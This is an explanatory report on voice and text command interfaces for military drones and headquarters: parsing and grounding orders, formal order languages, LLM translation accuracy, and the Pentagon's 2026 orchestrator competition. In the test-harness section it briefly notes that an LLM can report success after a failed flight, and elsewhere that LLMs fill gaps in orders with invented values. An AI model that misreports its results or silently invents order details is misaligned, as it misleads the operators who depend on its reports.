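# Natural-language command interfaces in military command and control: decision speed, reliability and human oversight

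## What is a natural-language command interface?

A natural-language command interface is software that accepts orders, questions or reports in ordinary speech or text and turns them into records, plans or machine tasks. Armed forces want it for work that officers now do with keyboards, menus, map overlays and radio logs. A patrol leader could speak a report and have the software fill in the form, or a planner could type a question and get an answer drawn from several databases. In more ambitious designs, one person states what a group of uncrewed vehicles should achieve and the software divides up the work. A Pentagon competition for "orchestrator" software has this aim.

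Newer versions rely on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone gives an example from the war in Ukraine. Soldiers type questions in plain language into a mobile app supplied by the American company Palantir, and an LLM selects the information that comes back. According to Laird (2026), in *Conversational AI and Intent Based Command*, what is new for headquarters staff is that officers no longer have to learn each system's menus and query language before they can use it.

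Armies hope that a natural-language command interface will shorten the time between somebody observing an event and a force acting on it. The questions are how much time it saves, and whether the saving is worth the errors that the software introduces and the control that a commander may lose. The evidence on speed needs care because most published figures come from planning software or older studies of how people enter data, and very little comes from anyone giving voice commands in combat.

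### From a sighting to an order

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that carry it out. Much of it is paperwork done under time pressure. Suppose a patrol sees armoured vehicles gathering near a river crossing (observation) and radios its headquarters (report). A duty officer writes the message down and marks the place on a map. The staff, who plan on the commander's behalf, work out what the sighting means and which units could respond (planning). They bring the commander two or three courses of action (COAs), each a candidate plan for achieving the mission. The commander picks one, changes it, or tells the staff to rethink (approval). The staff then write up the choice as an order and send it out (transmission), and the company that receives it moves (execution).

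Real orders often pass through more levels. An order that starts at a division goes through brigade, battalion and company headquarters before a platoon acts on it. Each headquarters plans its own part and rewrites the order for the level below, and information can be lost in each rewrite.

The decision cycle is the time from when an event is observed to when a force acts on it, including reporting, planning, approval and transmission. Military writers often picture it as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) traces the loop to the strategist John Boyd, who developed it to explain air combat in the Korean War. U.S. doctrine took from Boyd the lesson that success often depends on completing the loop faster and more accurately than the adversary. Accuracy matters as much as speed because a force that acts quickly on a misheard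 report may go to the wrong place.

Language software could enter the cycle at almost any stage. Laird expects it to help fuse sensor data, generate several COAs quickly, compare them and synchronise the action that follows, but this is a forecast of what should happen in principle and includes no timings. Drinkall distinguishes software that helps people observe and orient, such as the TITAN ground system, which gathers and displays battlefield data, from software that proposes decisions. Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit project that uses LLMs to draft plans and orders, is in the second group, so it affects which options a commander sees.

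Claims about faster command also need to be separated by cause. U.S. Army officials promise a vast increase in the speed of commanders' decisions in *Army leaders* (2026), which announces that the Next Generation Command and Control system is ready to spread across the force. They attribute the increase to unified data, which replaces separate systems for fires, logistics and airspace. A headquarters could gain that benefit without a language interface.

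### Commander's intent and mission command

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Under the U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019), commanders prepare the statement themselves, keep it to a brief paragraph, and deliver it in person where they can so that listeners can ask at once about anything unclear. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

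Mission command is an approach to C2 in which the commander sets the goal and subordinates decide how to achieve it within the commander's intent. The reasoning is that no one person has the knowledge or time to make every decision in a battle, and that the leader on the spot often sees more. Under the manual, subordinates must depart from their orders, while staying within the intent, when the orders no longer suit the situation and they cannot reach the commander, or when an opportunity would pass before they could ask.

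A good order in this tradition is deliberately incomplete. The manual reprints one from April 1864, in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, get as far as he could into the enemy's interior and damage its war resources. Grant said he would not lay down a plan of campaign and left Sherman free to do the work in his own way. Sherman replied six days later with a plan and restated in his own words what Grant wanted. The letter was enough between those two men, but a program that had to turn it into routes, timings and tasks would have to invent nearly all of them.

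The Americans learned to write this way from the Prussians. Patterson's 1995 monograph, *Commander's Intent*, describes how U.S. officers studied the Prussian army after its victories between 1864 and 1871. Eben Swift, who taught at Fort Leavenworth, used a German model to design the five-paragraph field order, and in 1905 the Army's first formal doctrine titled the order's second paragraph "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Both Swift and the Germans had noticed that sound plans could fail because the written order did not make the intention clear. One remedy was to post staff officers around the battlefield who knew what the commander wanted and could issue new orders in the commander's name. Designers of software that interprets intent are, in effect, trying to automate that staff officer's job. They have little standard to work from, since the Army, according to Patterson, still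 had no agreed definition of intent after ninety years of using the concept.

Laird thinks such software could strengthen mission command if it helps junior leaders understand the situation and explain their reasoning. Laird also warns that, over time, commanders who do their staff work through the tool may shape their intent to fit its assumptions about risk and about what a typical plan looks like.

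### Why military speech is already restricted

In conversation, people leave out most of what the listener can work out, and they reuse a small stock of words with many meanings. This makes everyday speech efficient, but in battle it has led to deaths. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War and the Battle of Gettysburg, where subordinates misinterpreted vague orders. Armies have responded by restricting the language they use in orders.

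Some of the narrowing helps prevent mishearing. The letters B, D, P and T sound nearly the same over a poor radio link, so soldiers use a phonetic alphabet and say Bravo, Delta, Papa and Tango. Call signs identify stations on the network. Procedure words, or prowords, each have one agreed meaning. "Over" means that the speaker has finished and expects a reply. An operator who missed a message asks the sender to "say again" and avoids the word "repeat", because to an artillery unit "repeat" is a request to fire again. Brevity codes shorten a longer message to a word or two; a pilot who calls "Winchester" has no ordnance left. As a safeguard, receivers also read important orders back to the sender, which soldiers call read-back.

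Order formats set out what an order should contain. The usual one is SMEAC, which stands for situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. The U.S. Army's current version calls the administration and logistics paragraph "sustainment". Because the paragraphs always come in the same sequence, a tired listener knows where to find the task and can notice when a paragraph is missing.

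The Department of Defense maintains a dictionary of more than 2,500 doctrine terms, and under the U.S. Army's *FM 1-02.1*, commanders and staffs from company to corps should use the manual's definitions and map symbols when they instruct subordinate units. Some military terms are still ambiguous. Before 2019, the Army used "mission command" for a philosophy, a system and a category of military function. Different generations of leaders had come to have different expectations of what the phrase meant, so the Army had to revise its doctrine to separate the three uses.

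Freestone places military speech somewhere between conversation and a programming language. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer must spell out everything the computer will need. Military speech is less ambiguous and more explicit than conversation, but it still depends on training and culture that the sender and receiver share. Software handles speech better in a fixed format, but the appeal of a language interface is that people can talk to it as they please. Freestone treats this trade-off as unavoidable, since more rigid input makes the tool safer but less useful.

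### Transcribing, structuring and interpreting

The phrase "voice command" covers three jobs, and a product may do one or all of them. Transcribing means recording the speaker's words as text. Structuring means sorting that text into the fields of a report or order form. Interpreting means working out what the speaker wants done and producing a plan or task to do it. An invented order shows the difference: "Bravo, move up to the bridge and hold it until Alpha is across."

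A transcript of this order contains only the sentence itself. If the software writes "ridge" instead of "bridge", a reader has a fair chance of noticing, because the map may show no ridge and Alpha would have nothing to cross. If the system keeps the recording, anyone in doubt can play it back.

Structuring produces a form that lists the unit as Bravo, the task as hold and the place as the bridge. If the form has no field for a condition, "until Alpha is across" may be lost, and the form will still look complete. Other systems and headquarters then treat its entries as facts. The original words may no longer accompany the entries, so the next reader has less to check them against.

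Interpreting a command requires information that the sentence doesn't contain, such as whether Bravo should keep the bridge open for Alpha or stop everyone else from using it, whether Bravo may fire first, and what should happen if Alpha never arrives. Getting any of these wrong produces a fluent plan with correct spelling and unit names, so proofreading will not find the error. Some of the missing information is so obvious to soldiers that nobody thinks to say it. Freestone's paper gives the example of a wish to avoid casualties, which people with a common education and training take for granted, but which neither a person nor a machine could extract from the words of the command alone.

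Other things being equal, an error does more damage as the software moves from transcribing to structuring to interpreting, because it is harder to notice and closer to action. But one wrong digit in the transcript of a target's grid reference can kill people, while a misinterpreted request for office supplies only wastes time. Freestone therefore sorts uses by their stakes. The Australian Defence Force grades consequences on five levels, from insignificant to catastrophic, and Freestone would limit LLMs to work in the bottom two, such as summarising documents, translating and querying internal databases. A buyer needs to rank uses both by what the software does and by what is at stake, since a high-stakes transcript deserves more checking than a low-stakes plan.

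### A person or a machine at the other end

The effect of a faulty order depends on who or what receives it. A company commander who is told to "hold the ridge" and finds no ridge on the map radios for clarification, as mission command expects. If an interface converts the same order into the coordinates of the nearest high ground and sends them to an uncrewed vehicle, the vehicle drives there.

Strict syntax gave conventional software some protection against bad orders, because a malformed command did nothing and only trained operators knew how to write a valid one. Freestone points out that a language interface removes this barrier, while the system behind it still executes whatever commands it receives. That system also still needs exact values. In Freestone's example, a traveller asks a software agent for a flight next Wednesday at around seven. The booking system requires a date and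 a time, so the agent must either ask which Wednesday the traveller means or guess. An interface given an order to move "at first light" to "the far side of the village" must also ask or guess, with less time for questions.

The effect an error can have depends on how much authority people give the software. Drinkall distinguishes chatbots that advise human decision-makers, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot carry them out, and agents with the authority to act. When the software only advises or suggests, a person has to act on a mistake before it has any effect. An agent can act on its own mistake unless its designers require someone to approve the action first.

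A human receiver can also misread an order. The cavalry officers who acted on the order to the Light Brigade misunderstood it, although they had military training and spoke the same language as the man who sent it. A person can catch an error that a machine would act on, but whether they do depends on how much time they have and how much they trust what is on the screen.

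## How does a spoken order become a task for a machine?

A spoken order goes through about nine steps before an uncrewed vehicle can act on it: audio capture, speech recognition, parsing, grounding, filling gaps from context, checking against constraints, planning, confirmation and dispatch. Products merge some of these steps and may reorder others. Suppose an officer radios this order to Eagle Two, a small surveillance drone: "Eagle Two, watch the bridge at grid 1234 5678 until 0600, stay west of the river, report any vehicle." The drone's autopilot can't use the order until software turns it into coordinates, altitudes and times.

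### From sound to a written record

The microphone and radio turn the officer's voice into a digital signal. If the officer starts talking a moment before the radio begins to transmit, the opening word, "Eagle", is lost, and no later step can recover it from the sound. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software then transcribes the signal. The transcript omits tone and hesitation, so a "five" spoken with doubt looks the same as one spoken with confidence.

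The digits are the most important part of this order. Four give the distance east and four give the distance north, which together locate a square ten metres across. If software wrote 9678 instead of 5678 for the distance north, it would place the bridge 40 kilometres too far north, while an error of one in the last digit would move it by 10 metres. Soldiers say "fife" and "niner" so that listeners don't confuse five and nine.

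Parsing turns the transcript into an action with its parameters. In an example from *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025), the software splits "Fly over the west side of the bridge and take a photo" into an action, a target location and a mission type. Eagle Two's order is harder to parse because it combines a task, a restriction and a standing instruction to report, and the parser must determine which of these "until 0600" applies to. The ban on crossing the river might end when the watching ends, or it might still apply on the flight home. The finished record contains only the reading the parser produced, so someone who sees only that record won't know that another was possible.

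Grounding links the words of the order to particular units, places, times and objects in the system's data. The software has to convert "Eagle Two" into one vehicle's network address, "the river" into a line on the map, and "0600" into a time on a particular date in a particular time zone. The grid reference is also incomplete, because the same eight digits recur in every 100-kilometre square of the military grid and the officer left out the two letters that identify the square. The word "bridge" and the grid reference should refer to the same object, so the software can check one against the other. If the map shows no bridge near 1234 5678, the software can stop and prompt the officer for clarification. If the map shows a road bridge and a railway bridge 30 metres apart, an officer who read the grid reference off a paper map could have meant either.

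*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for tools that turn English into formal logic. It scores each step of the translation separately, using thousands of sentences set in a warehouse, a search-and-rescue operation and a traffic-light system. Existing tools reliably picked out the phrases that described actions and got the logical structure right, but they struggled to connect those phrases to objects in the setting. In one warehouse sentence, for example, the tool has to match "long chair" to an object the system lists as a bench. Earlier studies often reported accuracies above 90 percent, but they typically scored only the logical structure or used test sentences whose correct links the researchers already knew, so an army should not treat those figures as the chance that an aircraft will fly to the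 right bridge.

Even after perfect grounding, the record has gaps:

| Field | What the officer said | What the officer left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Eagle Two | Who is giving the order; whether another drone may take over |
| What | Watch | From what distance and with which sensor; what to do if someone shoots at the drone |
| Where | The bridge at grid 1234 5678 | The 100-kilometre square; whether to watch the roads leading to the bridge |
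| When | Until 0600 | Start time, date and time zone; what to do afterwards |
| Constraints | Stay west of the river | Whether this covers the flights out and back; whether the air above the water counts |
| Reporting | Any vehicle | To whom, how soon and in what form; whether civilian and friendly vehicles count |
| Purpose | Nothing | Why the headquarters wants the bridge watched |

Software can fill some of these gaps from standing orders, earlier messages or default values such as "start now". It also needs the earlier messages to interpret words whose meaning depends on the conversation, such as Freestone's examples "here", "that" and "now". If the officer follows up with "move it back a bit", the software must have kept track of what "it" refers to. An LLM can supply a plausible value for almost any gap, which is convenient but risky. Strachan warns in *Team Players*, an article on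 the Pentagon's orchestrator competition, that LLMs tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions. In a finished form, an invented value looks the same as a spoken one unless the designers mark where each value came from.

The empty purpose field is the hardest to fill. If fog hides the bridge at 0300, a soldier who knows that headquarters fears an armoured crossing could move to a spot with a view of the approach road. A program working only from the officer's sentence would have no basis for that choice.

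### From the record to the drone

The software next compares the record with stored data about the drone, the airspace and the rules in force, and either clears the record or lists the conflicts. For example, if the officer speaks at 0200 and the drone can fly for 40 minutes on one battery, four hours of watching would need six batteries, not counting the flights there and back. The software can detect this conflict only because somebody entered the battery life, and it will miss a new power line that isn't in the database.

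A planner then turns the checked record into a route, an observation point and a schedule for the camera. It might choose a hill two kilometres west of the bridge, where trees block the view of the eastern approach. That plan would satisfy every field in the record, but the officer wouldn't learn of a vehicle coming from the east until it was on the bridge. The finished plan usually leaves out the positions the planner rejected, so the officer can't tell whether a better one was available.

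At the confirmation step, a person reviews the record or the plan and approves or corrects it. Whether they catch an error depends largely on what the software displays. If it only reads back the officer's words, the order will sound right even when the software has wrongly linked it to the railway bridge. A map showing the chosen bridge, the observation point and the river boundary would expose the mistake.

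Dispatch converts the approved plan into messages in the vehicle's protocol, often MAVLink, a common standard for drone commands and telemetry, and sends them. A restriction can still be lost at this step. If a drone must stay west of a river and all its waypoints are west of it, the drone will comply as long as it follows them. But if it has to steer around an obstacle, it could cross the river unless the software also sent the river as a boundary.

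### A fixed vocabulary

The simplest way to turn the words of an order into a task is to accept only a short list of commands. *Evolution of Language-Guided Control in UAV Systems* (Deasy, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Saephan and colleagues in which software matched words such as "left", "circle" and "spiral" to twelve segments of a flight path. The user confirmed each segment with "yes" or "no", and the software joined the segments into a route.

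That system could not accept Eagle Two's order, because it has no segment that means "watch" and no way to express a condition about vehicles. The operator would have to order a circle around the bridge, then personally keep the time, mind the river and look out for vehicles. However, the command list is short enough for a test team to try every command with many speakers and in heavy noise. Twelve commands, for example, make only 144 ordered pairs, so the team can test those too. The operator can also memorise the list and so learn exactly what the machine can do.

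### Battle management language and C2SIM

Battle management language (BML) is a formal, unambiguous language for orders and reports that machines can process. It grew out of training on computer simulations. Officers write their orders in ordinary military prose, which the simulations can't use, so armies employed experts to retype the orders as simulation commands. These experts were nicknamed "pucksters", according to Pullen's NATO lecture paper *C-BML History and Standards*. In 1995 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried a command language for simulated forces, but its complexity put soldiers off. A later U.S. Army project built a BML in the hope that it would one day serve robots as well as people and simulations.

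In 2005 French and American teams met by chance at a training conference, found they were doing similar work, and linked their planning systems and simulations. Other NATO countries joined them, and over four years the NATO group connected six C2 systems and five simulations. The military experts at its final experiment in 2009 judged the approach worth developing further.

Researchers in Germany and at George Mason University developed a grammar for the language. Each order begins with a verb, followed by the unit that gives the order, the unit that receives it, whatever the action affects, a place, a start time, an optional end time, a purpose and a label. Pullen gives the example "pursue BtlC CavB En towards Z at now in order to destroy En", in which BtlC orders CavB to pursue the enemy (En).

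In this pattern, Eagle Two's order would read roughly "observe HQ EagleTwo Bridge at 12345678 from now until 0600 in order to" and stop there, because the officer gave no purpose. The officer also didn't name the sender or the start time, and the grammar requires both. A format with compulsory fields therefore reveals such gaps before anything takes off. The river restriction and the instruction to report would have to follow as modifiers or separate orders.

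Agreeing on a standard was slow. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization approved the coalition version, C-BML, only in 2014. Many participants found the full version too cumbersome, so the standard included a lighter one. Because of the delay, national systems were using three versions that were not fully compatible when the NATO group gave its final demonstration at Fort Leavenworth, and engineers had to connect them with special server software. Even the full version of C-BML covered only manoeuvre warfare.

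Its successor, C2SIM, starts from a shared data model that working groups can extend to new kinds of operation, and each application extracts only the parts it needs. The *C2SIM Specification*, a short guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists two standards from 2020, one for the core and one for land operations. They define the information that systems must exchange but not how to transmit it. The messages use XML, a text format that labels each item of data, so software can check every message against a schema, a template of permitted fields and values. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence modelling and simulation standards profile* added C2SIM in October 2020 and marked C-BML as superseded.

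A formal grammar is easy to test because engineers can automatically generate thousands of valid and invalid messages and expect the same result every time. But a valid message can still name the wrong bridge, since the schema only checks that the place field contains a place. Officers also don't talk in Battle Management Language (BML). Somebody has to fill in a form or learn the grammar, so a voice interface needs a translator that turns ordinary speech into BML.

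### A language model with restricted output

An LLM can translate a spoken order into a task record. "Watch the bridge", "keep eyes on the bridge" and "I want to know what crosses that bridge tonight" can all produce the same record, without a list of approved phrases. Freestone recounts that from the 1960s many programmers expected programming languages to become more and more like English, until anyone could program without training. This failed mainly because English is ambiguous, but also because people leave out steps that a program needs. LLMs handle varied phrasing far better than anything available then, but the steps a speaker leaves out are still missing.

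In some designs the LLM fills in a schema, while in others it calls software functions, each with a name and a few parameters, such as "take off to 20 metres". Deasy describes a 2026 interface by Ramos-Silva and Burke that connects an LLM to a server of drone functions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving LLMs access to outside tools. The server sends the resulting MAVLink messages to the drone. The operator can swap one company's LLM for another's. A second connection, to a map service, lets the LLM look up places that the user mentions only by name.

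*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) sets out ten test missions for this kind of design. In the simplest, the drone climbs to 20 metres, hovers for about ten seconds and lands. In another, the LLM has to find the nearest hospital, fly the drone there at a safe altitude and return. The test software judges each mission from flight evidence, which is sensible because an LLM can report success after a flight that went wrong.

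Using a language model to interpret orders hurts predictability most. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the list had changed for no apparent reason. A varying list of suggestions does little harm, but a drone that hovers at 100 metres one day and 300 metres the next, after the same order, is a problem for other users of that airspace. Testers also can't try every sentence an officer might say, so a clean test record covers only a sample of possible orders.

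Designers respond by restricting what the model can output. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a system called TypeFly, which makes the LLM write in a small drone language with commands such as takeoff, move, rotate and sense. The restriction cuts the time to generate a program to less than half a second, about a tenth of what free-form code needs. That figure covers only writing the program, not the drone's full response time to a spoken order. *One For All* (2025), on farm robots, has an LLM write mission plans and checks each against an XML schema. Florea's master's thesis on spacecraft, *Automated Generation of Concept of Operations (ConOps) Through a LLM-Based Approach* (2026), limits the LLM to writing XML and generates the final program with conventional code that always produces the same result from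 the same input.

These systems combine an LLM with a formal grammar, which suits military orders better than either part alone. The officer can speak freely, and engineers can use ordinary methods to test everything that happens after the order is converted into a structured record. But a record can follow the grammar and still misstate the order, so most of the checking has to focus on the conversion.

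### Translating an order or planning the mission

An LLM that only translates turns the order for Eagle Two into the record. Conventional software then works out the route and reports a conflict if the battery is too small for the job. An LLM that also plans might solve the battery problem by calling in a second drone or landing Eagle Two on a roof with a view of the bridge. Either could be a good idea, but the officer ordered neither, and the building may be someone's home.

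Testers can score the translation of an order against a correct answer, but scoring a plan takes a simulation or an expert, because many plans are acceptable and some bad ones look acceptable. The same division between translation and planning exists at headquarters level, where *COA-GPT* (2024) uses an LLM to draft whole courses of action. In practice the two jobs overlap, because filling a gap in an order involves some planning. For example, if an order gives no distance and the LLM enters "500 metres", that choice sets how much risk the drone will run.

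Designers must also decide when the LLM runs. Stensrud, Gibson and King (2025), in *On-Demand Intelligent Agent Generation*, wanted to control simulated forces from plain-language instructions such as following a route and reporting enemy contact. They had an LLM write a short Python program beforehand, which a person read and corrected before it ran. They rejected asking the LLM for a new action at every tick of the simulation clock, because that would require too much computing with hundreds or thousands of simulated units and nobody could inspect the reasoning behind a given action. They told the LLM to leave a "TODO" marker wherever the list of available functions lacked an action it needed. The same marker would suit Eagle Two's order, where it is safer to leave a missing detail visibly blank than to let the LLM fill it with a plausible guess.

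Models that plan and act on their own still fail often. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026), an LLM had to bring a drone to a suitable viewpoint and report what was there. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 34.8 percent of missions, or 19.1 percent under a stricter scorer that accepted only the exact expected wording. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) reports a best mission success rate of 40 percent in simulation, although the LLM could only issue commands to turn or move. Both figures include errors in recognising objects and in flying, so they understate how well the models handled the language, but they do describe what a commander would get from handing over the whole job.

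### How accurate is the translation?

Stensrud and colleagues graded ten of their generated programs by hand. They gave each program one score for whether it ran and another for the share of the requested actions and conditions it carried out, with zero for a program that didn't run. The eight programs for step-by-step procedures averaged 0.875 on the first score and 0.756 on the second. Programs that depended on time did worst, averaging 0.667 and 0.619.

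The averages don't show how differently the two kinds of program failed, which matters for safety. As an illustrative calculation, dividing 0.619 by 0.667 gives about 0.93, so the time-based programs that ran did nearly everything the prompt requested. Most of their failures were crashes, which an operator notices. The distance-based programs all ran but carried out only 79 percent of their instructions, so about a fifth of the order was skipped without warning. The exact values mean little with only ten samples, and the researchers attributed some of the errors of meaning to careless wording in the prompts.

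Other researchers translate instructions into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at every moment and what must happen eventually. From a formula in this notation, robotics software can compute a controller that is certain to satisfy it, provided its model of the robot is accurate. Eagle Two's order might become three formulas:

- watch_bridge U time_0600
- □ ¬east_of_river
- □ (vehicle_seen → ◇ report_sent)

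U means "until", □ "always", ¬ "not", → "implies" and ◇ "at some time from now on". Two of the formulas are wrong, although they look faithful to the order. Under the strict definition of "until", the drone must be watching the bridge from the first moment, when it is still on the ground several kilometres away. The last formula sets no deadline for reporting a vehicle, so the drone could report it a week later. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses signal temporal logic, a related notation that can express deadlines, durations, places to avoid and sequences of tasks. A designer could use it to require a report within 60 seconds, but the officer never mentioned 60 seconds, so someone would have to choose that number.

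In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), Schön, Banse and colleagues at ETH Zürich doubted that the translator needs to generate text. Their software uses a small classifier, a model that picks from listed answers, to answer a set of questions about each instruction. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the questions are whether there is a place to visit, which place, whether there is a place to avoid, and which. Fixed code assembles the answers into a formula. For nested instructions that no list of questions could anticipate, a second version builds the formula one level at a time, so a wrong choice near the top affects everything below it.

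The team compared its translators with 25 language models that run locally, five of them fine-tuned for the task. It counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. On three benchmarks, the translators matched or beat the best of these models. On the benchmark of instructions for a mine rover, the most accurate fine-tuned language model made 3.6 times as many errors as the translators.

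The software is designed to output only well-formed formulas, so if an officer asks for something those formulas can't express, it still produces a valid formula, but one with a different meaning. Schön and colleagues also aimed to translate without ever asking the user for clarification. That makes sense for a benchmark in which each instruction has one intended meaning, but Eagle Two's order leaves more than a dozen points open, and the software should ask about several of them. All these accuracy figures come from typed instructions, so spoken orders would add speech recognition errors.

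### Running without a network

Enemy jamming can cut the link to a distant data centre, and commanders may not want to send their orders to one. But the most capable LLMs mostly run on their makers' servers or are too large for a single computer. The first obstacle to running a model locally is memory. At two bytes per parameter, for example, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) would need about 140 gigabytes. The classifier that Schön and colleagues adapted has 421 million parameters and needs less than one gigabyte. They ran their tests on a laptop and a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card.

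Speed is the other obstacle. An LLM runs once for every word or part of a word it writes, while the simpler version of the ETH classifier runs once per instruction. This is the main reason the team measured up to ten times lower running time and energy use for the classifier than for local language models. Energy use matters on a drone because its computer and motors share a battery.

Among ordinary LLMs, smaller models answer faster but make more mistakes. *Autonomous Navigation of Cloud-Controlled Quadcopters in Confined Spaces Using Multi-Modal Perception* (2025) measured this for models that generate drone commands. Mistral-Small3.2 was 72 percent accurate and took 8.2 seconds per response. Gemma 3 1B, with about a billion parameters, was 63 percent accurate and took 3.7 seconds. The much smaller SmolLM2 135M took a quarter of a second but was only 49 percent accurate, which would make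 it useless for orders.

Florea also notes that on cheap hardware with little memory, the LLM tends to lose track of long prompts, and the prompts are long because they include the rules and examples that keep its output correct. Florea partly solves this by storing the examples separately and inserting only those that resemble the current request. The farm robots in *One For All* avoid depending on a connection because the LLM plans only once, at the start, but it then can't revise the plan during the mission.

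For Eagle Two, the simplest design may be to run the language model at headquarters instead of on the drone. The order has to cross a radio link either way, and a short structured record uses less bandwidth than speech. A computer at headquarters can also be larger, use the full map database and show the officer the result before anything is sent. When a soldier talks directly to a nearby robot, the model has to run on board, and the designer has to accept a smaller vocabulary or more errors.

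## What has been built and tested so far?

Companies have been showing voice-controlled military drones since at least 2023, and U.S. soldiers have tried some of them on exercises. Much of the public information comes from the firms that sell the software, so the table gives the stage each system had reached by late 2026 and the source for that claim. "Announced" means someone has promised or presented the system, and "demonstrated" means its makers have shown it working in conditions they chose. "In trial" means soldiers or government evaluators have begun testing it, and "in use" means people rely on it for real work.

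| System | What people say or type | Stage | On whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (U.S.) | Orders to mixed fleets of uncrewed vehicles | In trial | The Pentagon; mostly unnamed sources for the entrants |
| Anura on small drones (U.S.) | Spoken flight orders | In trial with Army units; in use by some special forces | Primordial Labs, through the trade press |
| Anura in combat vehicles (U.S.) | Spoken orders to radios, cameras and drones | Announced | The two companies involved |
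| Fury (U.S.) | A mission in plain language | Demonstrated | Scout AI |
| Anduril headsets (U.S.) | Spoken requests and drone orders | Announced | Anduril, through the press |
| Palantir's mobile app (Ukraine) | Typed questions | In use | Freestone |
| Maven Smart System (U.S. and NATO) | Typed questions, alongside maps and menus | In use, though the share of work done in ordinary language is not public | The U.S. military and NATO |
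| Ushkuynik's group control software (Russia) | Spoken or typed missions | Announced | The developer, through Russian media |

### The Pentagon's orchestrator competition

On 13 January 2026 the U.S. military opened a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO), software that lets one person direct many uncrewed vehicles. The organisers are the Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (which brings commercial technology into the armed forces) and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (part of Special Operations Command). The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers prizes totalling up to $100 million and requires the software to accept voice, text and haptic (touch) input.

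The Pentagon's earlier Replicator programme aimed to buy thousands of small autonomous drones but missed a delivery goal, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. The article describes the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as essentially Replicator under a new name. Buying more drones doesn't help a commander who can't spare a soldier to fly each one. Earlier Navy events had put several machines under common control, but they involved about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres or aircraft flying choreographed patterns.

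The competition runs in sprints, short stages of increasing difficulty. Companies could join only before the first sprint, and any company that fails a sprint is eliminated. Those that show their software works are supposed to move straight into follow-on contracts. The process was meant to move quickly. Applications closed on 25 January, and Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports that selected companies had to be ready for testing within ten days of being notified.

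The guidance to companies includes sample orders. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which names the vehicles and a standard formation, so a fixed grammar could handle most of it. Another is to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasks unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo". This order is much harder to handle because the software has to decide what counts as a threat, and the order leaves out what the vehicles should do once a threat crosses the line.

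Under the same guidance, the orchestrator must keep working when its connection comes and goes, and may eventually have to run without cloud access. It must also show operators accurately which vehicles they can still reach, so that they don't think they have control when they don't.

The day after the launch, the Pentagon released a video of an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which one drone led three others in a strike on three simulated tanks. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one person designated the targets and left the details to the software. The experiment tested coordination between drones and provides no evidence on whether software can interpret an order given in ordinary language.

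### The entrants

The competitors' names come from Bloomberg, which relied mostly on anonymous sources and documents it had seen. SpaceX and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, entered together and expect to work on the whole project, according to DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge*. The first of the project's five phases involves only software. Later phases use real vehicles and extend to "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

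OpenAI has a narrower role as a partner in two successful bids by defence companies, one led by the autonomous-vehicle maker Applied Intuition. Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's models would turn a commander's spoken words into digital instructions but would not fly the drones, integrate weapons or have authority over targets (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). OpenAI would therefore translate orders, while other companies would handle mission planning. Several people familiar with the contest want all generative AI limited to translation.

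Google entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, advanced past selection and then withdrew. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), citing people briefed on the matter, reports that Google notified the government on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but internal records show that the decision followed an ethics review. In UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a repost of the longer Bloomberg story, a Google spokesperson says the company "decided not to pursue a bid", which is hard to reconcile with its having already submitted a successful proposal. The spokesperson didn't address questions about the ethics review.

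Anthropic applied too, while it was arguing with the Pentagon over military limits on its technology. It proposed using its Claude model to translate a commander's intent into instructions and to coordinate the fleet, but not to select targets or make weapons decisions. People would be able to monitor the system and stop it. A person familiar with the bid says in NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, that the company judged the proposal did not violate its own ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon didn't choose the proposal, and Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir was among the companies selected.

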